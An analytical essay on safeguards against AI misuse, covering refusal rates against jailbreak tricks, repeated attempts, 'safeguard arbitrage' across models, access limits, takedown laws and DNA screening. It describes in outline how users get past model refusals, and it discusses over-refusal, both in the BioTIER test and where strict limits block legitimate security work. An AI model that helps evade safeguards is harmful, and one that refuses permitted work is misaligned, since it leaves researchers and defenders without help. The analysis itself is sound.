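Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers, can block what the model lets through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used known kinds of trick to obtain forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, almost a fivefold reduction.

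The benefit is smaller against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may draw attention. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, and monitors more of their activity at once to recognise attacks spread over several conversations. Its test didn't measure how many real attackers gave up.

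Strict safeguards also hinder defenders, who need many of the same abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its limits will block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced functions and plans to widen access for defenders later.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer division for biology. Of its 542 test questions, a model should refuse 249 for all ordinary users, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer 144 for everyone. A model that refuses every question about viruses would do well on the first group and badly on the last, so the test detects excessive caution as well as carelessness.

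They also warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a user takes each question to whichever model will answer it. Suppose three models each refuse 90 per cent of dangerous questions, but each answers a different 10 per cent. Someone with access to all three can get answers to 30 per cent. Making one model stricter may protect its developer's reputation more than it protects the public.

Anthropic committed to keeping classifiers, access controls and security measures at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would first have to conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it would have to stay more protective than the other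 developer.

### Prices, identity checks and account limits

Raising the price of an AI model discourages an offender only if the price is a large part of the cost of each attempt, or close to what the attempt earns. Heiding and colleagues model automated phishing e-mails that each cost four cents for the AI and one cent for the internet address, and earn about $1.70 on average. If the AI became ten times as expensive, each e-mail would cost 41 cents and still be very profitable. If only 11 per cent of recipients clicked, as in the Reuters test, each e-mail would earn about 35 cents, less than the 41 cents it cost. Every honest customer would also pay the higher price.

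Account limits are more selective, because honest users seldom need to write to thousands of strangers. But they work only if new accounts are hard to get. If an extra account costs an offender a dollars and allows L messages before the company closes it, then

**added cost per message = a / L**

When accounts are free, the price of a fraudulent account, a, is close to zero and a message limit achieves little. If identity checks raise that price to $20, a limit of 1,000 messages per account adds two cents to each message, and a limit of 100 adds 20 cents. Identity checks and message limits therefore work best together.

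OpenAI's 2025 framework lists three ways to justify a release: robust refusals, "trust-based access", and monitoring that catches offenders before the harm grows too large. Monitoring limits volume even when it doesn't prevent the first attempts. *Path to Astra* describes such measures but doesn't report how many offenders they stop. The best real-world evidence on charging for access comes from Grok, whose public image output fell sharply after X limited it to paying users. Offenders who run a model on their own computer have no account to limit, and when offenders steal access, the account's owner pays for it.

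### Takedown duties and the image-abuse laws

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. For fakes of adults, the publisher must have intended or caused harm. The law also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

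This law acts almost entirely on distribution. It does not generally forbid making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it, or supplying an app that makes one. In the formula for harm per image, c + v × s, it reduces v, the number of people who see the image, but not c, the harm done by making it.

The effect of a 48-hour limit depends on how quickly people view the image. Suppose an image gets half its remaining views each day. Removing it two days after it appears prevents a quarter of the views. But the 48 hours start when the victim requests removal. If she finds the image and reports it three days after it appears, and the platform takes the full 48 hours, removal prevents only about 3 per cent. Removal may still matter a great deal to her, since it can stop a future employer from finding the picture. Someone who edits the image slightly, or shares it in private messages, can avoid the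 search for identical copies.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have objected that platforms may remove lawful material rather than investigate each request, and that the law has no specific penalty for false requests. Their concern about the short deadline is reasonable, although a longer one would help victims less.

The law in England and Wales covers making a fake intimate image as well as sharing it. Sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes, has been an offence under the current law since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That offence came into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. It can apply even if nobody else sees the image, so Parliament has in effect decided that c is greater than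 zero.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence covering AI tools made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. In January 2026 ministers said they would also use the bill to ban nudification tools, and the next month they proposed a 48-hour removal duty like the American one.

A ban on tools acts on their diffusion. It could remove an app from British stores, which would raise the effort and skill needed to make a fake. People who have already downloaded a model would keep it, and some users would turn to foreign sites. A ban limited to tools designed for undressing people would not clearly cover a general image generator such as Grok. The offence of creating the image is therefore important because it applies whatever tool the person used, though police will rarely learn about pictures that stay on one phone.

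Takedown duties help much less with fraud, because a scam message may do its damage within minutes. Filters and advertising rules act earlier. Meta's requirement of 95 per cent certainty before a ban protected honest advertisers but let suspected fraudsters keep advertising. Lowering the required certainty would immediately reduce the distribution of scams, without making any AI model less capable.

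### DNA screening and software patching

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity. These checks act on the success rate, because a person with good instructions still needs materials. They work whether or not the person had help from AI, and regardless of which model they used. CSIS reports that an update of the US screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later, and recommends extending the framework to public and private laboratories.

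Screening protects less if people can obtain the material in other ways. If two independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, screening that cuts one of them to 1 per cent lowers the chance that at least one works only from 19 to about 11 per cent. People may also respond by starting with the unscreened route. Screening is most valuable when every supplier does it and the other routes are also difficult.

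Patching software makes attacks on a known flaw fail, and AI can help here too. CSIS reports that systems built for a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Flaws are often easier to find than to fix. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Faster reconstruction can shorten the time an intruder has to do damage.

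Small businesses are often slow to install patches, as with the PHP flaws, so attackers may target them when large companies update quickly. Total harm can then decrease while a larger share of it affects the people least able to recover. Automatic updates would protect small businesses without requiring any expertise.
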